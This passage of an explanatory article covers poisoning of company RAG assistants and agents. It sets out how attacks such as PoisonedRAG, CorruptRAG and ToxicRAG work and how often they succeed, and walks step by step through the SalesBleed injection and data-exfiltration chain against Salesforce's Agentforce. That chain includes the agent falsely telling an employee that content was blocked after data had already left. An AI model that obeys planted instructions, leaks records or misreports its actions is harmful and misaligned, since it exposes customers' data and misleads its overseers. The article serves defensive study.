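# Company question-answering systems that learn from their users: how they are poisoned, what they can trust and how an attack is noticed

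## How does a company question-answering system work, and who can change what it reads?

A company question-answering system searches an organisation's own documents and answers questions from employees or customers in ordinary sentences. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which researchers introduced in 2020. The software first fetches passages relevant to the question, then a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, writes an answer from them. The model can therefore draw on price lists, contracts and policies that were never in its training data, and an employee can update the answers by updating a document.

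Anyone who can change the text that the system reads may be able to change its answers. Poisoning means deliberately placing false or manipulative content where the system will later read it or learn from it. Some assistants also learn from their users by storing their corrections, keeping information from earlier conversations or being trained further on their ratings. Each of these gives users some influence over later answers.

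### From document to answer

Suppose an employee asks such an assistant how large a refund may be without a manager's signature. The finance department's policy page sets the limit at €200, but an attacker wants the assistant to answer €2,000. The assistant shows a thumbs-up button, a thumbs-down button and a box labelled "suggest a correction" under every answer.

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. The software collects the knowledge base, which is all the documents, pages, tickets and stored answers it will search, and cuts each text into passages, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as units. If one passage holds the €200 limit and the next holds an exception for gift cards, a search that finds only the first will produce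 an incomplete answer. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026), a design for searching enterprise documents, lists this splitting of related information among the problems that standard systems handle badly, even though its own passages overlap.

A second program, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as its position in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. This vector is the passage's embedding. When the employee's question arrives, the same program embeds the question too. The retriever, the component that ranks passages by how closely they match the question, then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, commonly by cosine similarity:

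cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The upper part, the dot product, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The lower part divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions count. The score runs from −1 to 1. For example, with vectors of two numbers, q = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match, while q = (3, 4) and p = (4, −3) give 0. Real vectors are longer. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), which tests retrieval methods on companies' financial disclosures, uses 384 numbers per passage. It scales every vector to length 1 in advance, so the formula reduces to the dot product.

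This formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true, when it was written or who wrote it. A passage that puts the refund limit at €2,000 will be about as close to the employee's question as an otherwise identical passage with €200. Commercial products add other signals. Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, the documentation for linking outside sources to Microsoft's Copilot assistant and search, lists query match, freshness and user context, and states that the ranking treats external and internal results equally. Freshness helps against an old policy that nobody deleted, but not against a page that somebody has just falsified.

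The retriever passes only the K highest-scoring passages to the model. K has to be large enough to include the passage with the answer, but a large K fills the model's input with marginal material. *Beyond Similarity Search* sets K at 8 and caps the retrieved text at 9,000 characters. Several of the K passages may be near-copies of one statement, as *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* also describes. Because K is fixed, a planted passage (one that an attacker wrote or altered to change an answer) can push out a genuine one. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, notes that planted passages form a majority when there are more than K/2 of them, which means at least five when K is 8.

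Finally, the software assembles a prompt, the complete text given to the language model, from the developer's standing instructions, the K passages and the question. The instructions in *Beyond Similarity Search* tell the model to answer only from the excerpts, to cite a source for every claim and never to guess at relationships missing from the text. These rules keep the model close to its sources but don't protect against a false source. A model that follows them perfectly will still report €2,000 and correctly cite the planted passage.

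The prompt is also one continuous text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. A model can therefore treat a sentence inside a retrieved document as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material that someone gives it to read. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) accordingly draws two trust boundaries, one where outside documents enter storage and the other where retrieved passages enter the prompt. An attacker's text can persist after it crosses the first and influence the output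 once it crosses the second.

### What an agent adds

In the basic pipeline, the software searches once and the model writes once. NIST defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for instance, by calling a function that the output selects) and feeds the result into the next prompt. According to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), older systems perform one fixed search before generation, while in agentic systems the model's own reasoning determines when to search, what to search for and how.

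Commercial assistants already fall between the two. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a feature that answers from a firm's connected apps and runs multiple searches to resolve conflicting details. Microsoft's Copilot Chat only reads from connected systems by default, but a company can extend it with tools that write to them. The documentation gives resetting passwords and creating tickets as examples of what custom agents can do.

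An agent that searches repeatedly might find the €2,000 refund limit in a chat message, search again, find the policy page and report the conflict. But it also reads more text during each task, so it has more chances to encounter something planted. If the agent also has a tool for issuing refunds, a false limit is more dangerous because the agent may pay out €2,000 on its own, without an employee having to believe the limit first.

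### Who can write to the knowledge base

Most laboratory studies of poisoning assume that the attacker can already add text. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lets its attacker add one document per target question but does not establish whether any particular company would allow this. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats the realistic attacker as one who can insert documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) argue that it is often unrealistic to assume write access to proprietary or curated collections, and instead study public web pages where anyone can comment.

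The objection holds for a closed archive that a few people maintain, but it is weaker for the knowledge bases that companies actually connect. *RAGSmith* (2025) lists specifications, tickets from the project tracker Jira, long PDF reports, incident reviews and meeting transcripts among their usual contents. Microsoft offers more than 100 ready-made connectors, including ones for wikis, network file shares, the customer database Salesforce and the helpdesk system Zendesk. OpenAI's example of a useful briefing draws on chat messages, emails with a client and escalated support tickets. Clients and customers write some of this text in the ordinary course of business, so they can add to what the system reads without breaking in.

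Synchronisation removes a step at which a person might have checked the content. Once an administrator has set up Microsoft's synced connectors, they periodically check the source and automatically update the search index with new, changed and deleted content. Anyone who edits a connected wiki page therefore changes what the assistant reads, even if they don't know the assistant exists. *TriShieldRAG* points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, a widely used tool for finding nearby vectors, does not track document ownership or write authorisation, so the surrounding system must do so.

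Companies do control who can read each document. Microsoft's index stores an access list with each item, OpenAI limits ChatGPT to what each user may already view, and *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) includes the same kind of filter in its architecture for companies that run everything on their own machines. Such a filter keeps a planted passage from reaching people who lack access to the document, but passing the filter is no evidence that the passage is true. For example, the whole support team can read a support ticket even though a customer wrote it.

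The table lists the main stores through which someone could change what an assistant like the one in the refund example reads. The middle column shows who can normally write to each one. An administrator can usually change any of them, and the details vary by company.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Whom the effect can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pages (wiki, policy site) | Administrators; employees with editing rights | Everyone who may read the page |
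| Synchronised mail | Employees; any supplier, customer or stranger who sends a message | Usually one user, the owner of the mailbox; more with a shared mailbox |
| Synchronised chat | Employees; suppliers or customers admitted as guests | Everyone with access to the channel |
| Supplier files (catalogues, manuals, contracts) | The supplier; the employee who uploads the file | Everyone with access to the folder |
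| Tickets | Customers and employees; anonymous visitors where the helpdesk accepts open email | Everyone who may read the queue |
| Web forms, reviews and comments | Customers; anonymous visitors | One session if an agent reads a single entry and discards it; everyone if the system indexes the entries |
| Corrections | Employees who use the assistant; customers or visitors if it is open to them | One session if the correction stays in the conversation; one user or everyone if the system stores it |
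| Saved memories | The user; indirectly an outsider whose link or document the user opens | Usually one user, in all later sessions; everyone if users share one memory |
| Ratings | Anyone who sees the buttons | Nobody at first; everyone after training on the ratings |

The first six rows concern text that the system searches. The last three concern text that it stores from its users, where the person who enters the text may also be the victim. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers found, in 60 days of email traffic, 50 distinct prompts with which 31 companies tried to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. When the user clicks the button, the assistant receives the instruction as though the user had typed it. Microsoft adds that the effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants and over time.

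Ratings affect the system through this route only if someone trains a model on them. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from business workspaces, so a firm that uses such a workspace with the default setting faces less risk from its users' ratings than a firm that tunes its own model. NIST counts human feedback among the stages of training that attackers can poison, since developers may gather it from many people.

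Researchers have studied how to exploit these entry points much more than how to guard them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 papers on attacks, 42 of which describe attacks that work mainly by placing content before retrieval. Of its 56 papers on defences, only 4 describe defences that act mainly at that point, for example by checking where a document came from. These counts don't measure how often real attackers use the same routes.

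### A false answer, an unwanted action, a data leak

An attacker who gets text into the system may be trying to cause a false answer, an unwanted action or a data leak. In the refund example, the attacker wants a false answer, so that the employee reads €2,000 and acts on it. An unwanted action requires an agent with tools, which might issue the refund, close a fraud case or change a supplier's bank details. In a data leak, information reaches someone who should not have it. For example, a line in a customer's ticket could cause the assistant to include another customer's address in its reply.

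NIST classifies attacks slightly differently. It groups false output and the hijacking of agents together as integrity violations, treats leaks as privacy compromises, and adds attacks on availability, which might leave the assistant unable to answer refund questions at all. Separating answers from actions is useful for a company because an employee who finds €2,000 surprising can ask a colleague before acting on the answer, while an agent may complete the payment before anyone can check it.

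The aims also overlap. Xu and colleagues observe that any of the classical objectives can escalate from an incorrect or leaked answer into an unsafe action. A false statement about the limit is enough to cause this if an agent consults it before paying, even if the text contains no hidden command. A filter that looks only for instructions would miss such a statement.

### Poisoning and ordinary error

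Most wrong documents result from ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. Somebody forgets to delete last year's policy, types an extra zero or copies a draft into the wrong folder. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test collection modelled on internal company knowledge, includes questions for which both an old document and its replacement exist. If the retriever returns only the old one, the system presents outdated information as fact. A medical study, *Contradictions in Context* (2025), took questions from Australian consumer medicine leaflets and retrieved research abstracts from different years. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the models' answers less consistent and less accurate.

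The damage from such faults can be large. *RAGStress* (2026) built a knowledge base of 182,546 documents and added faults that imitate ordinary decay, such as stale or mis-entered facts, wrong digits, clutter from old versions and contradictory statements. When the model had neutral instructions, the faults that changed the meaning of the content overturned 25% to 72% of the answers the system could give from clean documents. The documents came from existing test questions and the faults were artificial, so these figures measure how sensitive the models were to bad text, not how much bad text a typical company holds.

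Poisoning in the strict sense requires intent, but researchers also use the word more loosely. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) applies it to outdated documents, and *RAGStress* has a category called "relevance poisoning" for clutter that builds up in an untidied collection. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes a related distinction in its test data between misinformation documents, which contain a plausible wrong answer, and temporal documents, whose answer was valid at an earlier date. The only sign that a temporal document is outdated is the date on it.

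In the refund example, an investigator cannot tell from the wrong answer alone whether it came from an attack or a mistake. An employee could have typed €2,000 instead of €200 by accident, and the assistant would repeat the figure either way. A mistake appears on whatever page its author was editing, and it usually stays corrected once someone fixes it. An attacker chooses which question to target, can word the passage to match it, and can put the passage back through another entry point after it is removed. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs the passage's provenance, which is the record of who wrote it, when, through which channel and with whose approval.

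## How can one planted document change the answer?

An attacker who adds a false page to the knowledge base has not yet changed any answers. When an employee asks the question that the attacker has in mind, the retriever must select the planted passage as one of the K passages it gives the model. The model must then believe that passage, usually while honest passages that contradict it sit in the same prompt. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who presented their work as the first attack of this kind, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Together they give the probability of success:

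P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong answer | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the share of cases in which the model gives the wrong answer when the planted passage is in its prompt. "Wrong answer" here means only the one the attacker chose, such as €2,000. The formula leaves out cases in which the model would have given that answer without the planted passage, which are rare when the false answer is unusual.

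### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the refund assistant retrieves three passages per question (K = 3), and an employee asks about the refund limit. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank before the attack | Rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note: the limit is €2,000 | 0.88 | – | 1 |
| Policy page: the limit is €200 | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
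| Exception for gift cards | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
| Old ticket about a €150 refund | 0.69 | 3 | 4 (not retrieved) |

The planted note replaces the old ticket in the top three results, but the policy page stays. The model therefore receives both €2,000 and €200 and has to choose between them. If the attacker had written the note carelessly and it had scored only 0.66, it would have ranked fourth and not reached the model.

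Employees phrase the question in different ways, so the scores vary. Suppose 100 employees ask about the limit, the retriever selects the planted note for 90 of them, and the model gives 54 of those 90 the wrong answer, €2,000. Then P(retrieved) is 0.9, P(wrong answer | retrieved) is 54/90 = 0.6, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

A company can lower either factor. If better control over the search index limited the note to reaching the model for 30 of 100 employees, the result would be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the note still reached the model for 90 employees but the model's answer followed it only one time in five, the result would also be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

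The attacker needs both factors to be high, and text that raises one may do nothing for the other. Zou and colleagues showed this with several simpler attacks on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Text that repeated the question always reached the model but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time, since it contained no answer. Strings of random characters tuned to match the question succeeded 1% of the time. When the passages were plausible false statements with nothing added to match the question, the retriever selected only about half of them, and the attack succeeded for 69% of the questions.

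PoisonedRAG therefore builds each planted passage from two parts. One closely resembles the question. A language model writes the other, which states the false answer in ordinary prose. When the passages had both parts, the retriever selected 96% of them and the attack's success rate rose to 97%.

### When the attacker writes the whole context

Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG as a preprint in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They chose 100 questions from each of three public collections, picked a false answer for each question and planted five passages per question in the knowledge base, the same number that the retriever returned. When the attacker had no access to the retriever or the model, the attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the collection and which of eight language models wrote the answers.

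A large knowledge base offered little protection. The three collections held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages, and the attack worked about as well on 21 million passages from Wikipedia. Nearly all of the passages are about other subjects, so the planted ones compete only with the few on the same subject.

However, the high success rates come from a set-up that favours the attacker. With five planted passages and K = 5, an average of 4.8 of the 5 passages that the model read on Natural Questions came from the attacker, so it rarely had a genuine passage to compare them with. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test does not measure whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence. In the refund example, it would be like removing the policy page from the prompt and then marking the model's answer wrong for not mentioning €200.

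Zou and colleagues' own measurements support this objection. The attack's success rate fell once the retriever returned more passages than the attacker had planted, because the extra passages were not planted. The rate was very high when the attacker had written more than three of the five passages, and lower when the attacker had written only a few.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with a single planted passage per question. It succeeded for 52% to 69% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, depending on the model. *ToxicRAG*, which tested smaller models and used a different rule for counting success, reports 30% to 46% for the same one-passage attack. One plainly false statement is therefore much less effective than five, but it still often works.

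One planted document can change the answer partly because often only a few of the retrieved passages help answer the question. Zhang and colleagues took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had a language model judge which of the top five passages for each were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. The rest were related to the question but neither supported nor contradicted the answer, so only one or two passages may contradict a planted one.

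### Making the honest passages look out of date

Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack, CorruptRAG, for cases where honest passages are present. The planted passage describes the true answer as outdated information that many sources still repeat, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. One version uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template into more fluent text.

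With one planted passage and five passages retrieved per question, CorruptRAG succeeded on 85% to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Results on the other two collections were similar. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference, even though the planted passage was then greatly outnumbered.

A plausible explanation is that CorruptRAG gives the model a reason to discount the majority of passages. An ordinary false passage becomes less convincing with every honest passage that contradicts it. But if the planted passage has already described the contradicting passages as outdated, each honest passage matches that description. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests is consistent with this. When they gave the model additional correct information, the success rate of single-passage PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%, while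 the success rates of the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 95–97% to about 80%.

This makes the attack particularly difficult for companies, because their policies do change. A note stating that the €200 limit has been replaced looks like any other policy update, and an assistant is usually right to prefer newer information. The passage also contains no command for a filter to find. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as a detector of embedded instructions. It caught 95% of the planted passages with explicit instructions on what to answer, but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages.

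Other single-document attacks make the false answer look better supported. Zhiyuan Chang and colleagues introduced one called AuthChain in *One Shot Dominance* (2025). Its planted document gives a chain of connected evidence for the false answer and attributes that evidence to an authority. The attack relies on looking more credible than the honest documents and doesn't need to call them outdated.

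*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, combines the two approaches in a short story. The document presents the true answer as one people used to accept, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that now endorse the false one. Before planting the document, the attacker's software checks whether a language model that reads only this document gives the false answer. If it doesn't, the software revises the text.

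The table shows the success rates that *ToxicRAG* reports for one planted document per question. The ranges cover four small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
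| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The table is evidence that a passage that explains the change persuades a model more often than a bare false claim, but it is much weaker evidence that ToxicRAG is better than AuthChain. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks were not necessarily tested on the same questions. In a separate test with the same language model, retriever and value of K, ToxicRAG succeeded on 71% of the Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main experiment. This 17-percentage-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain on any of the three collections.

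The knowledge bases were also unusually small. For Natural Questions, the index held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so about 47% of what the retriever gave the model came from the attacker, including some documents that addressed other questions. MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, was closer to a real collection. There the attacker's share of the retrieved material fell to 14%, and ToxicRAG's success rate was 61% to 63%.

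Even so, the MS-MARCO result is not reassuring, because most of the attack's failures came at the search stage, where a better-matched document might have got through. The retriever returned at least one planted document for 66% of the questions. If the attack could succeed only in those cases, the models gave the false answer in more than 90% of them.

A planted passage's content mattered more than its rank in the search results. On Natural Questions, a PoisonedRAG passage ranked first for 90% of the questions and a ToxicRAG document for only 47%, but ToxicRAG succeeded far more often. If a planted passage is among the K that the model reads, a more convincing story can make up for a lower rank.

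### One attack on four system designs

These results come mainly from the basic pipeline. When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that could search repeatedly, their success rate dropped to between 52% and 72%, even with five planted passages per question. In May 2026, Korn, an independent researcher, systematically compared four designs, using the same model, GPT-5-mini, in each and planting a single document for each question.

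The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions and a knowledge base of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn kept only questions for which the top ten search results included a passage with the correct answer, so every design had access to that passage. He also removed questions for which the attacker's answer might have been correct.

The plain pipeline placed the top ten passages in one prompt. The agentic design let the model decide what to search for, read individual documents and search again. The debate design, a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG, gave each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies discussed their answers over several rounds, and another copy summarised the outcome. The fourth design was a recursive language model, which writes small programs to search a large body of text and calls itself on selected parts. It received every passage from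 every article that appeared in the top 100 search results, typically about 2,600 passages.

Korn ran each design without an attack, with an ordinary false passage in the style of the encyclopedia, and with the fluent version of CorruptRAG. Both planted passages supported the same false answer. The ordinary passage resembles an honest mistake in the knowledge base, because its author didn't try to match the question or discredit other sources.

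The results for the plain pipeline fit the two-factor formula. The retriever selected the ordinary false passage for about 61.5% of the questions, and the attack succeeded in 52.1% of those cases. The product is 32.0%, close to the overall success rate of 32.8%. The difference comes from questions for which the system gave the false answer without retrieving the planted passage. CorruptRAG raised both factors. The retriever selected its passage almost every time, and the overall success rate was 83.0%.

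To compare the designs fairly, Korn also did a count limited to the questions that each design answered correctly without an attack. The attack figures in the next table use this count. The two columns on the right show how many percentage points of CorruptRAG's advantage over the ordinary false passage come from better retrieval and how many from more persuasive wording.

| Design | Correct without an attack | Success of ordinary false passage | Success of CorruptRAG | Advantage from retrieval | Advantage from wording |
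|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% | 17.4 | 33.8 |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% | 3.5 | 30.9 |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 0.1 | 8.2 |

Korn calculated the effect of wording from the questions for which the design had retrieved both planted passages, each in its own run. Any difference in success on those questions must come from the passages' content. He attributed the rest of the gap to retrieval. Repeating the calculation over all 921 questions gave much the same pattern. For the plain pipeline, wording accounted for 32.2 points and retrieval for 18.0.

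The agentic design resisted ordinary errors well. It could search for more documents and go with what most of them stated. When asked who became chief executive of the Indian company Wipro in 2016, the plain pipeline gave the attacker's answer. The agentic system reported that several documents named Abidali Neemuchwala, one contradicted them, and it was following the majority.

CorruptRAG reduced this advantage because it gives the model a reason to distrust the majority of documents. Some of the attack's characteristic wording about outdated sources or recent data appeared in 63% of the agentic system's wrong answers, compared with 34% of the plain pipeline's. Searching again doesn't help much if the model treats each additional honest document as outdated too.

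The persuasive wording made no measurable difference to the debate design's results. Korn suggests that the discussion may remove the attacker's phrasing before the final answer, although the planted claim survives. The design also failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when the knowledge base contained nothing false. Some of these failures may come from Korn's implementation, which used a different language model from the original system and changed what the copies saw of one another's answers. The figures are therefore weak evidence about debate in general.

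The attacker succeeded least often against the recursive design, but that design also read far more text, so the planted passage was one of about 2,600 instead of one of ten. Korn could not determine how much of the improvement came from this dilution and how much from the way the design compares sources. Dilution may not explain all of it, since the ordinary false passage reached the recursive design for about 94.5% of the questions and still succeeded less often than in the plain pipeline.

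The extra reading takes time and money. The recursive design typically took 79.5 seconds to answer a question, compared with 11.0 seconds for the agentic design and 6.4 for the plain pipeline. Korn roughly estimated that each question cost 6 cents with the recursive design and about a tenth of a cent with the agentic one. A company might accept the delay and cost for a contract review, but probably not for every question about refunds.

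### Wrong answers and undecided answers

The gap between the designs also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Korn counted a response as a success if it contained the false answer and didn't settle on the correct one, even if it offered both answers without choosing. In the refund example, "the limit is either €200 or €2,000" would count as a success for the attacker, just like "the limit is €2,000".

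A wrong answer and an undecided one are very different outcomes for someone who has to act on the response. Korn's breakdown of the responses to CorruptRAG separates the two. The plain pipeline was outright wrong on 72.6% of all 921 questions, the agentic design on 29.3% and the recursive design on 29.2%. The debate design was outright wrong on only 1.5%. The attack's success rate against it was still 51.9% over all questions, because nearly all of the responses counted as successes left the question undecided.

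By this count, the recursive design has no advantage over the agentic one. It left fewer questions undecided but made just as many definite errors. Some of its errors were unrelated to the attack, since it also answered 6.8% of the questions wrongly when the knowledge base was clean, compared with 2.3% for the agentic design. The large improvement over the plain pipeline remains under either definition.

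An automated judge, also based on GPT-5-mini, sorted all the responses into categories. Korn compared its labels with human labels on 384 responses, and they agreed on 86.5%. The judge reliably recognised confident wrong answers, but only 48.5% of the responses it classified as giving the correct answer and warning about a conflicting document belonged in that category.

This error has little effect on the success rates, because the responses in question were mostly correct answers without a warning. But it affects how often the systems appeared to detect the attack. The judge classified 21.6% of the debate design's responses as correct answers with a warning, compared with 14.9% for the agentic design, 12.7% for the recursive design and 7.5% for the plain pipeline. Korn estimates that the true rates are about half as high. An employee could therefore receive the right answer from any of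 these systems without learning that someone had tried to change it.

Every design used the same model, GPT-5-mini, so the experiment isolates the effect of the design but cannot show how other models would behave. Korn cites RAG Security Bench, a 2025 comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defences by Baolei Zhang and others, which found that systems using Anthropic's Claude models were markedly more resistant than the rest. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and stronger models might reject more planted passages. But Korn's attacker did not adapt the text to each design. An attacker who knew that the company used an agent could write a passage to mislead it.

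### From Wikipedia to company documents

The researchers ran all of these experiments on systems they had built from public data. In August 2024, Ayush RoyChowdhury and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had already described ConfusedPilot, a group of attacks on a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365. They placed documents with false business information where Copilot could find them, and Copilot repeated the false information even though accurate documents were available. Some of the planted documents also contained instructions to the assistant, so the results do not isolate the effect of the false statements.

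Copilot could still use a document's content for a time after the document was deleted. The researchers linked this to caching, the temporary storage of retrieved material for faster reuse. The results apply to Copilot as it was in 2024, but they show that a commercial system could be vulnerable to a planted file, and that an administrator who removes the file should check whether the answers have changed.

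The Wikipedia experiments measure success much more precisely, but a company's knowledge base differs from Wikipedia in ways that affect both factors of the formula.

One difference is that Wikipedia often states a fact in several articles, while a company may state its refund limit on a single policy page. The agentic design benefited from being able to count independent sources. With only one policy page, the system has one honest passage to compare with the planted note, and a second search finds no further support for €200. Old tickets and emails that mention the limit may add support, but they may also describe exceptions or earlier limits. None of the four studies tested questions with exactly one honest source, so the size of this effect is unknown.

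Language models are trained on Wikipedia, and Korn notes that GPT-5-mini may sometimes have resisted an attack because it had learned the correct answer in training rather than because it evaluated the documents well. It cannot have learned a refund limit that appears only in a company's internal files, so the published success rates may be too low for company-specific facts.

An attack's success also depends on the type of question. In Korn's experiment, the attack misled all four designs on 119 of the 921 questions and none of them on 114. The correct answers to the 119 questions had a median length of 15 characters and were typically names, dates or numbers. The correct answers to the 114 had a median length of 56 characters and often consisted of several parts. Many of the facts that employees look up, such as limits, prices, deadlines and account numbers, are also short.

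Other differences favour the company. The researchers wrote each planted passage for the exact wording of a test question, whereas an attacker has to guess how employees will ask. Rewording the questions reduced the attacks' success only modestly, however. When Zou and colleagues reworded questions from the Natural Questions dataset, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87%. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, the rate for the template version of CorruptRAG fell from 97% to 91%. A company can also give its official policy pages priority over tickets and chat messages, which none of the tested systems did.

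An attacker who can edit existing pages has an easier task than the attackers in these studies, who only add text and leave the existing passages in place. If someone changes €200 to €2,000 on the policy page, the retriever will find that page as reliably as before, and the model may be given nothing that contradicts it. This resembles the original PoisonedRAG experiment, in which nearly all the text given to the model came from the attacker. That experiment exaggerates the danger of a single added document, but it may be a reasonable guide to what happens when an attacker controls a company's only source for a fact.

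## What happens when an agent reads text that outsiders submit?

The passages planted in those experiments were meant to make a model accept false information. An outsider can also write text that tells the model what to do. In the refund example, a customer could file a ticket about a late parcel and add a sentence asking the assistant to pay €2,000 and close the ticket. An assistant that only answers questions might repeat the request in a summary, but an agent that can issue refunds might carry it out.

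This is indirect prompt injection, which is possible because the task and the tickets reach the model in one continuous prompt. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give less weight to instructions inside retrieved material. Both measures make the model less likely to follow such instructions, but neither rules it out. Language models have no equivalent of the method that prevents SQL injection, in which a programmer marks an input as a value in advance so that the database never runs it as a command.

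The boundary is also unclear in the tickets themselves. They are full of legitimate requests that a support team wants its agent to act on, such as a customer asking for a call before Friday, so an agent that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be of little use.

An injected instruction often reaches the model more easily than a false fact does. A passage containing a false fact has to outscore other passages on a particular question. But when an employee asks an agent to go through all the new tickets, the agent reads every one, including the attacker's, so the retrieval factor in the formula, P(retrieved), is close to 1.

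### Outside text, private data and a way out

How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on what else the agent can access. In his blog post *ForcedLeak*, Simon Willison called a flaw in Salesforce's agent product a "classic lethal trifecta" bug. The lethal trifecta is his name for the combination of text from outsiders, access to private data and a way to send data out. With all three, an attacker can submit text instructing the agent to send them the private data.

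An injected instruction can leak private data to an attacker only if the agent reads text the attacker can write, has access to the data, and can send information out. Suppose the support agent reads customers' tickets and can look up any customer's address, but its answers go only to the employee and contain no links or images. An injected instruction might make the agent show the employee the wrong address, but the attacker would not see that address. If the agent can send email but has access only to public product manuals, it has nothing secret to send. If it reads only documents that the finance department maintains, the attacker must first find a way to change one of them.

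Access controls offer little protection because the agent usually has the same access rights as the employee using it. If the employee can open the customer database, so can the agent, even while it is reading a ticket from an outsider who cannot.

An unwanted action requires less than a leak, because the agent doesn't need access to anything confidential. An agent that reads tickets and can issue refunds is exposed to this risk.

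### SalesBleed, step by step

In September 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, a chain of three flaws in Agentforce, the agent product that Salesforce sells alongside its customer database. Salesforce customers can put a form on their public website that turns each enquiry into a lead, a record of a potential buyer. Anyone can fill in the form without an account, and Zenity's researchers used it to submit a lead containing hidden instructions.

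The lead then stayed in the database like any other until an employee asked Agentforce to process it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian-language news report, that the agent read the planted text as part of its task and could look up other records that the employee had access to. The researchers had it collect company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they noted that the instructions could have asked for any data the agent's record-query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

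The agent didn't need an email tool, because it could write the data into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it tried to load the image, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker's side. Infosecurity Magazine describes the route as DNS-based. DNS is the internet's directory, which translates server names into numerical addresses. A browser has to look up a server's name before contacting it, and a lookup for a name in the attacker's domain can end up at a directory server that the attacker runs. Data written into the name can therefore leave the company even if the image doesn't load.

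Salesforce's safeguard against this, Trusted URLs, was meant to block links and images from domains that a company has not approved. It handled certain domain endings and character sequences incorrectly, so the researchers' address got through. Antipov adds that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content even though the request had already been sent.

The other two flaws involved Slack, the workplace messaging service. Slack automatically opens links in messages to generate previews, so a link containing stolen data could leak it as soon as the message appeared. Agentforce could also reply in Slack discussions without requiring confirmation or clearly showing who had initiated the message, so an outsider could use the company's agent to send employees fraudulent messages.

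Researchers call such attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. An employee still has to ask the agent to process the record, but processing records is the agent's normal job. The record also stays in the database, so the instructions could take effect on any later request about the same lead.

Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce on 1 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine dates the repair of the Trusted URLs check to 18 August, while Antipov says it was confirmed on 19 August, so that part of the chain went unrepaired for about 11 weeks after the report. Salesforce's repair of the whole chain was confirmed by 21 September, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. Slack now requires the user's confirmation for risky actions by default. Neither account reports a theft by anyone outside the research team.

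### The same form a year earlier

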